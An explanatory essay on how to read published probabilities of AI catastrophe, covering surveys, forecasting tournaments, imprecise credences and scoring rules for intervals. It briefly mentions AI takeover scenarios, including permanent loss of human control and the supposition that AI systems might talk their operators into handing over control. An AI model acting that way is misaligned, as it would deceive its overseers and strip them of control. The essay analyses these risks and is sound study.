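# Stating and using probability ranges for AI catastrophe

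## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe means

Researchers, company executives and forecasters have published many probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Some people give a single number, such as 10%. Others give a range, such as 10 to 25%, or use only words, such as "meaningful risk". Anyone basing a decision on one of these statements needs to know which event the speaker meant and, if the speaker gave a range, what its two ends stand for.

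A stated probability of AI catastrophe reports a credence, which is a person's degree of belief that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 10% chance is a credence of 0.1. Nobody can calculate the figure from past cases, since no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. A person's credence in an AI catastrophe is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and people who use the term often leave the event and the date unstated. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some speakers mean literal human extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01%, by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that the people listed define "doom" differently. The spread therefore reflects differences in definition as well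 as disagreement about AI.

### The event

In June 2026, researchers at MIT published the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) a similar question. The panel's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even assuming very fast AI progress, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

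The MIT and LEAP estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they use very different thresholds for catastrophe. The MIT experts counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a single cyberattack could qualify if its losses exceeded $100 billion. The LEAP question required more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, to die within five years.

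The LEAP experts' estimates changed just as much when the institute changed the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

Permanent loss of control over AI is another distinct event, and it need not kill anyone. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, now sees a "meaningful risk" that humans will very soon lose control of AI, disastrously and permanently (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He treats mass death as a further step, saying that after such a loss "most people could die" (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).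 Suppose someone puts 20% on permanent loss of control and thinks that one such loss in four would end in extinction. Their probability of extinction is then 5%, and they could give either 20% or 5% as their p(doom).

The event a probability refers to becomes even less clear when others repeat the estimate. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" at the level of human civilisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes the same range in a list that begins with a survey figure for extinction, although Amodei's words cover much more than extinction.

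Survey respondents may overlook even careful wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which participants received one of three versions of a question about extinction. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. The median answer was 10%, even though this is a special case of the first event and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the more specific description seems to have drawn higher estimates. The difference between 5% and 10% in a survey like this should not be given much weight.

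### The date

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI "could kill all humans" and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company and had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints both messages. Hubinger's period runs to September 2036, while Coxon's ends in 2030 at the latest.

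The two dates are easy to confuse because Hubinger's reply began "Jacob is correct here". A week later, Shendruk (2026), a critic of p(doom), confused them in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoting Hubinger correctly but then describing the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. This error more than doubles the near-term risk. If the danger were equal in every year, 10% over ten years would come to about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and someone who expects the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable would give an even lower figure.

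Shendruk also turned ">10%" into "a one in ten chance", but Hubinger had given a minimum and no maximum, so 11% and 60% both fit the original estimate. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, likewise put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

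The LEAP experts' estimates depend heavily on the date. Assuming rapid progress, they give a median probability of 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The date made little difference in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. When Grace and colleagues added "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. The researchers may have thought that nearly all the danger lies within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the date.

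*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a remedy for vague predictions from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He recommends tying the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is not much use when the prediction is that everyone will die. Forecasts can still specify measurable outcomes and deadlines, though. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock takes part in, has AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths upwards. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

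### The conditions

Some figures assume that people build very advanced AI, and others include the chance that they do not. The two are related by a standard rule of probability, in which the upright bar means "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe | advanced AI) + P(no advanced AI) × P(catastrophe | no advanced AI)

A forecaster might agree with the LEAP medians for 2100, which are 10% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks) and 2% if it is slow (AI remains a capable assistant). If those were the only two possibilities and the forecaster thought rapid progress 25% likely, the overall probability would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The forecaster could truthfully tell a journalist 2%, 4% or 10%, depending on whether the answer assumed slow progress, made no assumption about progress, or assumed rapid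 progress.

Hubinger's estimate concerns AI that does not exist yet. Hubinger added that the danger does not come from present models, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. In a much-cited result from the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, but their answers were also conditional because they assumed AI that outperforms humans on all tasks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

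The other hidden assumption is about policy. Someone who expects governments to step in before things go wrong may give a low overall number while thinking that unrestrained development would be extremely dangerous. Christiano's warning about permanent loss of control is conditional: "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment". The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard added a condition to the extinction question from the 2023 survey by inserting the word "unimpeded" in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The added word is one possible explanation for the difference. The paper also points to the self-selected audience, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between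 the surveys.

### Sceptics and concerned experts

People disagree enormously about the probability of AI catastrophe even when they share a definition, so vague questions cannot explain all of the disagreement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, describes the clearest demonstration, an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. FRI recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics were two AI experts and nine superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The 11 concerned participants were all AI experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and members of the effective altruism community had suggested them.

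All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. At the start, the median estimate was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued, in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the median estimates were 0.12% and 20%, respectively.

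Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main source of disagreement. The participants also did not expect the next few years to settle much. They searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views. One of the best they found, about tests of what AI systems can do autonomously, would on average close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair. The groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group relied on the precedent of humans, whose arrival drove many less intelligent species extinct.

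The institute then broadened the question to cover severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. The two groups nearly agreed on this question after differing 250-fold on the earlier one, so the size of their reported disagreement over AI risk depends on which question is quoted. The concerned group's figures also depended on expected policy. Of the six members who lowered their estimates during the project, three attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public.

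The gap between the two groups' probabilities does not show how much each group thought it knew. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) splits an opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will come, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The implied probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. A sceptic with parts of 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned expert with parts of 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 has a probability of 25%. These two see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they do not know. The probabilities alone cannot rule out that the real groups were like this, but Lohn doubts it because their arguments suggest that they judged the case for catastrophe differently.

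### Published estimates

Another often cited figure comes from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction, and IDM reports only the 3% figure as the tournament's result.

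| When | Who | Estimate | Event | Horizon and condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | 88 superforecasters | median 0.38% | fewer than 5,000 people left | by 2100 | Lohn |
| April 2023 (history) | 11 sceptics, before discussion | median 0.1% | extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| April 2023 (history) | 11 concerned experts, before discussion | median 25% | extinction or unrecoverable collapse | by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
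| 2023 (history) | 1,321 AI researchers | median 5% | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | no date | Grace and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | 272 experts | above 10% for each of 18 risks | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | by 2030 | IDM |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | median 2% or 10% | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100; slow or rapid AI progress | Forecasting Research Institute |
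| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | Axios |
| October 2026 | AI forecasters | below 5% | about a billion deaths | by 2050 | Harford |

The rows from 2022 and 2023 predate several years of very rapid progress and should not be quoted as current opinion. No newer survey of AI researchers has simply replaced them. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) had more than 4,000 respondents for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and believe it is the largest such survey. Its central question, as the team describes it in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, was "What worries you most about AI?" Existential threat did not dominate the answers. This gives some indication of researchers' priorities, but a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still put the probability of extinction at 5%.

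### Four readings of "1 to 20 percent"

Even when the event, the date and the conditions are all clear, a report's estimate of a "1 to 20 percent" chance of catastrophe could mean at least four things.

A stated range could be an imprecise credence. An analyst may find that the evidence rules out any probability below 1% or above 20% but gives no reason to favour any value in between. The analyst's credal set is the set of probability distributions they regard as compatible with the evidence. Each distribution assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes. The credal interval for an event runs from the lowest to the highest probability that the set gives it, here 1% to 20%. An imprecise credence does not assign weights to the distributions in the set.

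The set of distributions contains more information than the interval. Suppose every distribution in the set makes catastrophe five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, with intervals of 1 to 20% for rapid and 0.2 to 4% for slow. The analyst is then sure that rapid progress is worse, but someone who saw only the intervals might miss this because they overlap.

A range could be a second-order distribution, which assigns weights to the possible probabilities and so averages to a single number. An analyst who gives three-quarters weight to a model that implies 1% and one-quarter to a model that implies 20% has an overall credence of 5.75%. With equal weights, the range would still be 1% to 20%, but the overall credence would be 10.5%.

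Lohn uses a die to show how these two readings differ. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. The die could have one to four stars, so the credal interval for rolling a star runs from 1/6 to 4/6. If you assume that each hidden side has a 50% chance of having a star, you get a second-order distribution with a mean of 5/12, or about 42%. Lohn also offers 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The interval follows from what you have seen, while each single number requires an extra assumption about the hidden sides.

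A range could be the spread among several experts, where one says 1% and another says 20%, but neither has a range in mind. This spread may be narrower or wider than any one expert's uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both across all their questions about AI and found that uncertainty within individual experts and disagreement between them each made up roughly half of the total variation. A range built only from the experts' best guesses would have left out the uncertainty within individual experts. Experts may also differ because some know the subject less well. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

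A stated range could also be a rounded guess. Someone who says "1 to 20 percent" may mean "unlikely, but much too likely to ignore", and could as easily have said "2 to 25". Axios observes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The figures for Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about AI, are of this kind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10–20%, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. Harford reports that in a recent BBC interview, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

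### Telling them apart

Both ends of a probability range should answer the same question. The LEAP medians for 2100 are 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so summarizing them as "2 to 10 percent by 2100" would combine answers to two different questions. If the two ends come from different experts, the range is the spread among them, and each expert may also have a range of their own.

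If one person gave both ends of the range, it helps to ask whether some values between them are more likely than others, and what single number they would use if they had to. Someone with a second-order distribution can explain the weights and calculate the average. Someone with an imprecise credence will say that the evidence does not single out any number, and that picking one would be arbitrary. A rounded guesser will often name a number readily, so it also helps to ask why the range stops where it does, for example what rules out 0.5% or 30%. Someone with an imprecise credence should have an answer for each end.

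Lohn proposes that policymakers ask experts how likely the catastrophe is, how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. If the evidence is weak on both sides, the stated probability mostly reflects ignorance, whatever form it takes.

Public statements rarely come with this much detail. Amodei's 10–25% sounds like one person's range, but in the quotation he doesn't say whether he considers some values in it more likely than others. He later told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could be the top of the old range, a new best estimate, or a figure for a slightly different event.

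## Whether to hold a single number or an interval

Philosophers disagree about what to believe when the evidence does not single out one probability. Some think a person should then hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities. Others think a single number is always acceptable, because a person can express any doubts about it with further probabilities.

### Thin evidence

The best-known defenders of imprecise credences are the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley. Levi wrote in 1985 that on some evidence a numerically determinate judgement "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes this and disagrees, partly because people with imprecise credences can turn down a series of bets that guarantees them a profit.

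Joyce's argument compares two coins. You have watched a hundred tosses of one, and about half came up heads. The other comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, and you have never seen it tossed. If you have to use single numbers, you will probably put heads at 50% for both, although you know much more about the first coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is the direction it points, from the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is. With imprecise credences, you can represent the difference between the coins by putting heads at 50% for the familiar coin and 0 to 100% for the factory coin.

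Joyce adds that holding a single number for the factory coin commits you to precise judgments about other bets. The usual way to arrive at 50% is to treat every bias as equally likely. Every number of heads in a hundred tosses, from 0 to 100, is then equally likely too, so the chance of fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17/101, or 16.8%. The chance of rolling a one with a fair die is 16.7%. You would therefore have to think it a mistake to bet $100 on the die rather than on fewer than 17 heads, and Joyce doubts that anyone knows enough about the coin to think that. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that you can have a credence without being sure that your evidence justifies it, so you can also be unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake.

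Another argument for intervals is that they can represent a lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly. Suppose your credal interval for heads on some coin is 40 to 60%. A bet that pays $100 on heads is then worth between $40 and $60 to you, while the same bet on a fair coin is worth exactly $50, and you may have no preference between them. If you thought the two bets equally good, an extra dollar for choosing the fair coin would make you prefer it. With the interval it needn't, because $51 also lies between $40 and $60. People are often in this position when they compare a well-measured danger with a poorly understood one, and a single number for each danger cannot represent it.

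An interval also lets you refuse to bet. If a ticket pays $1 when some event happens, and your credence in that event is 10.5%, you should be willing to buy the ticket for anything under 10.5 cents and sell it for anything over, so you find one side of the trade acceptable at every price. With an interval of 1 to 20%, you can refuse both to buy and to sell at any price between 1 and 20 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such refusals as part of what it means to suspend judgement.

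A wide interval can reflect conflicting evidence as well as scarce evidence. If one reliable witness says that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one says that it favours tails, you have plenty of evidence but still cannot settle on a number. An interval of 1 to 20% for AI catastrophe could likewise come from someone who knows little or from someone who has found strong arguments on both sides.

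### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described bets on which many people have preferences that no single set of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one marble, and each winning bet pays the same prize.

| You win if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| red | 1/3 |
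| blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. When the same people choose between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow", many pick "blue or yellow". Each time, they pick the bet whose chance they know.

No probabilities r, b and y for the three colours make both choices maximise the expected prize. Preferring red to blue requires r > b, but preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r.

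A credal set can account for the choices. It contains a distribution for every possible mixture, from no blue marbles to 60. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case will prefer red to blue, because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 with red and 0 with blue. They will also prefer "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow", because the lowest chance is 2/3 with the first and 1/3 with the second. The chances of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every distribution, so the chance of "blue or yellow" is precise.

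The urn is better evidence about how people choose than about how they should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the tendency to avoid the unknown colours is robust in many experiments, though some studies have found it less often than researchers used to assume. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers you a bet may well know something you don't. Suspicion of this kind can lead even a person with precise credences to avoid those colours.

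### Weights over the possible probabilities

A precise Bayesian, who assigns exact probabilities to beliefs and updates them on evidence, can represent the difference between the two coins with a second-order distribution. Likewise, a forecaster who gives equal weight to two models of AI development, one implying a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other 20%, averages them to 10.5%.

For a one-off decision, a forecaster who gives equal weight to probabilities of 1% and 20% needs only their average, 10.5%. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the expected loss is ½ × 1% × L + ½ × 20% × L = 10.5% × L. A forecaster who was sure that the probability was 10.5% would calculate the same expected loss and make the same choice.

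The spread matters when more evidence can arrive. If a safety test is four times as likely to give a bad result under the 20% model as under the 1% model, and bears on nothing else, a bad result moves the odds between the models from 1:1 to 4:1. The forecaster's credence then rises to 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%. If a good result is four times as likely under the 1% model, it would lower the credence to 4.8%. Someone certain of 10.5% would not change their estimate after either result. The forecaster with the wide spread therefore has much more reason to pay for the test, or to delay an irreversible decision until the result is in.

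The coins differ in the same way. If you start by treating all biases as equally likely, a single head raises your credence in heads for the factory coin from 50% to 67%. For the familiar coin, after a hundred tosses with 50 heads, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. Philosophers call this resistance to new evidence resiliency. It gives a precise Bayesian no reason to prefer a one-off bet on the familiar coin, but people who share Ellsberg's preferences think there is one.

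Defenders of intervals ask where the weights come from. Even with equal weights, the result depends on how you describe the unknown quantity. Suppose you know only that the probability of catastrophe lies between 1% and 20%. If you spread your weight evenly over the percentages, the average is 10.5%. If you instead describe the risk as "one in N", with N between 5 and 100, and spread the weight evenly over N, the average is 3.2%. If you spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, you get 6.3%. Your credence has changed by a factor of three without any new information about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real case from climate science. The time ice stays in a cloud is inversely related to how fast it falls, so a modeller cannot be evenly uncertain about both.

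Carr replies that the ends of an interval are just as arbitrary. In an example of Elga's, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely it is that the next object is toothpaste. Carr argues that if no evidence supports 44% over 45%, none supports an interval of 20 to 80% over one of 20 to 80.001% either. You could widen the interval to 0 to 100%, but if you did that whenever you lacked known chances, you could hardly be more confident of one everyday claim than of another. You could also make the ends fuzzy by giving less weight to values near them, but Carr sees no difference between those weights and a second-order distribution. Carr thinks people facing unclear evidence should have a precise credence and be uncertain whether it is the rational one.

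Holding a single number and holding an interval both require some choice that the evidence does not settle, but the choices aren't always equally serious. In Ellsberg's urn, the contents of the urn determine the ends of the interval, and a forecaster would have to invent any weights for the values between them. By contrast, a forecaster with two worked-out models of AI development, and some evidence about which is better, would throw information away by reporting only "1 to 20%". Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, suggests that nobody has to choose, because a point and an interval describe two different aspects of the same vague credence.

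### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on the published probabilities of extinction from AI. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities to unique events. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

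The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases. A car insurer can look at thousands of drivers in the same city, and choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI extinction, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They call this a difference of degree, since analysts forecasting elections and wars also have to decide which past cases are similar enough.

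The deductive way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a trusted model. This works fairly well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers have tried to use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level intelligence requires. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than the asteroid ones, and point out that the estimates do not address loss of control.

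That leaves subjective judgement, where the forecaster asks for trust without showing a method. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of its AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and a quarter put it at 12% or higher. Among superforecasters, the 75th percentile was only 1%. Participants gave these estimates after months of trying to persuade one another. Their written reasons contained few quantitative models and a lot of speculation that anyone could offer, such as that AI systems might talk their operators into handing over control.

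Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Forecasters have replied that people who use vague words make the same guesses without stating them. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has a rough probability in mind, but nobody can check or compare it until the official gives a number. Numbers also show where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute needed them to find that its sceptics and concerned experts disagreed far more about this century than about the next thousand years. And a forecaster who regularly updates a number gives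 policymakers some warning when the danger grows, even if the first number was doubtful.

A reader commenting below the essay makes a more damaging objection, that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the essay's own policy claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The commenter asks how they can be so confident about the effect of restrictions if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

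The critique is much stronger against single numbers than against wide intervals. If past cases, models and expert judgement cannot single out a probability, that is a reason not to treat 3% or 0.38% as a measurement. Giving no estimate at all would be justified only if they also could not rule any probability out, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe that. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they commented that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic, which puts their own threshold near 0.015%. They also say that the superforecasters' figures deserve more trust than the AI experts', though even the superforecasters' may be vast overestimates. Following their recommendation that policies suit "a range of possible estimates" also requires a range.

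Their point about legitimacy still holds. A government might accept an interval of 0.01 to 12% as a fair summary of the evidence and still decide that it needs firmer grounds before restricting anyone. That is a judgement about how to treat people under uncertainty, and officials can debate it more openly if they state the interval.

### Rewarding an honest number

Forecasters usually establish a track record through scoring. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true credence. The most common is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome. A forecast of q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not.

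Suppose your true credence is p. Your expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Your report q doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so reporting your credence p minimizes your expected penalty. If your credence is 10%, your expected penalty is 0.09 if you report 10%, and 0.10 if you report 0% or 20%.

Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, the same honest forecast of 10% would have an expected penalty of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for a forecast of 0%. Anyone with a credence below 50% would minimize their expected penalty by forecasting 0%.

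A forecaster with a second-order distribution should report its mean. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the logarithmic score, another proper rule, pushes forecasters towards the top of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event then happens. But they note that the mean is still the best report under this score. The mean can be well above the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

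### Scoring an interval

There is a proof that no equally simple score exists for intervals. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) begins with an obvious adaptation of the Brier score, which uses the more favourable end of the interval: the top if the event happens and the bottom if it does not. A forecast of "0 to 100%" then gets a perfect score every time.

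Penalizing width is the natural remedy, but it can still reward people for misreporting their intervals. Seidenfeld and colleagues try adding the width of the interval to the penalty. A forecast of 25 to 75% then gets 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while a flat 50% gets only 1/4, so people whose true beliefs are intervals would do better to report a single number. A smaller penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. If you add only a quarter of the width, 25 to 75% gets about 0.19, while both a flat 50% and "0 to 100%" get 0.25. Everyone whose interval centres on 50% then does best to report 25 to 75%, whether their true interval is wider or narrower.

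Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. A score is strictly proper for intervals if a person's one best report is always the interval they actually hold. No continuous score with a single real number as its value meets this standard. Any such score that is strictly proper for single probabilities will give some people who hold intervals no reason to report them truthfully.

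They get round the result by scoring the two ends of the interval separately. The score for the lower end adds an extra penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen, and the score for the upper end adds it if the event does happen. If a forecaster's true interval is 1 to 20%, and they judge each report by its worst expected penalty over that interval, the worst case for the lower score is a probability of 1%, so the best report is 1%. For the upper score, the worst case is 20%, so the best report is 20%. This works only if the forecaster never accepts a worse result on one score for a better result on the other. If the two scores are added together, as they are with ordinary prize money, a person whose true interval is 0 to 100% gets a penalty of 2 for reporting it and 1.5 for reporting 50%.

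Schoenfield (2015), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, uses a related proof to conclude that a duty to hold imprecise credences cannot rest on accuracy. The proof compares any interval for the probability that a coin lands heads with a single number, using any reasonable numerical measure of accuracy. As the single number rises from 0 to 100%, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises smoothly from the minimum to the maximum, so at some point it equals the accuracy of the interval. That number and the interval must also be equally accurate if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, one would be as accurate as the other on heads and more accurate on tails, which Schoenfield assumes a good measure never allows to happen to a coherent belief. So for every interval, some single number is just as accurate however the coin lands.

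Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, accept that conclusion but still defend intervals. They trace the impossibility to the requirement that rational people regard their own belief as the only rational one, and propose requiring only that they regard it as one of the rational ones. Scores for intervals then become possible, but under their other conditions every such score treats an interval exactly like some single number inside it. For example, a score might treat 1 to 20% as 10.5% and 0 to 100% as 50%.

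They don't mind this, because they think that imprecision expresses the quality of the evidence. They compare a historian who knows that the American president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with someone who believes that every nineteenth-century president did. Both are right about Arthur, but only the historian has good evidence. If they are correct, a score based only on outcomes cannot show whether "1 to 20%" was a better response to the evidence than "10.5%". However, *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some measures of accuracy do favour imprecision, but only in combination with particular decision rules.

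Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) make a more practical proposal in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They prove a version of the impossibility result and attribute it to the forecaster's indecision. Someone with a credal set often cannot say which of two reports has the better expected score, because the distributions in the set rank the reports differently. Their proposal therefore also involves the person who will use the forecast.

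The decision maker first announces a lottery over ways of weighting the distributions in the set that the forecaster will report. The forecaster then submits, say, "1 to 20%". The decision maker draws one set of weights, uses it to average the probabilities, takes the best action for that average, and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. A forecaster who falsely reported "1 to 10%" would expect a worse action under some draws. If the lottery covers all the weightings and every probability has a single best action, reporting the true range is the forecaster's only best strategy.

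This avoids the theorem by giving up a fixed score, but it has drawbacks. The forecaster has to evaluate the payment using the weights that the decision maker draws, although a defender of imprecise credences may see no reason to adopt anyone's weights. The available actions must also be finely graded, because a choice between banning a technology and allowing it cannot show whether the top of someone's interval is 20% or 21%.

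### Forecasts that nobody can score

All of these methods need a recorded outcome, and no one would be around to record extinction. Even the Brier score then fails to reward honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p but reports q can be penalised only if humanity survives, so the expected penalty is (1 − p)q². Reporting zero minimises that penalty whatever the forecaster believes.

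Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be weak evidence about who was right. A sceptic who puts the risk by then at 0.1% gives survival a 99.9% chance, while a concerned expert who puts it at 25% gives survival a 75% chance. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by only about 4 to 3, and the result would arrive too late to guide policy on AI.

Researchers can instead score forecasts of nearer events, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or how much damage they will cause. Narayanan and Kapoor support this and agree that predicting AI milestones well is evidence of skill at predicting further ones. Such a record is weaker evidence about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants found no question resolving by 2030 that would close much of the gap between them, so a sceptic and a concerned expert could both forecast the next few years well and still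 disagree about the end of the century.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

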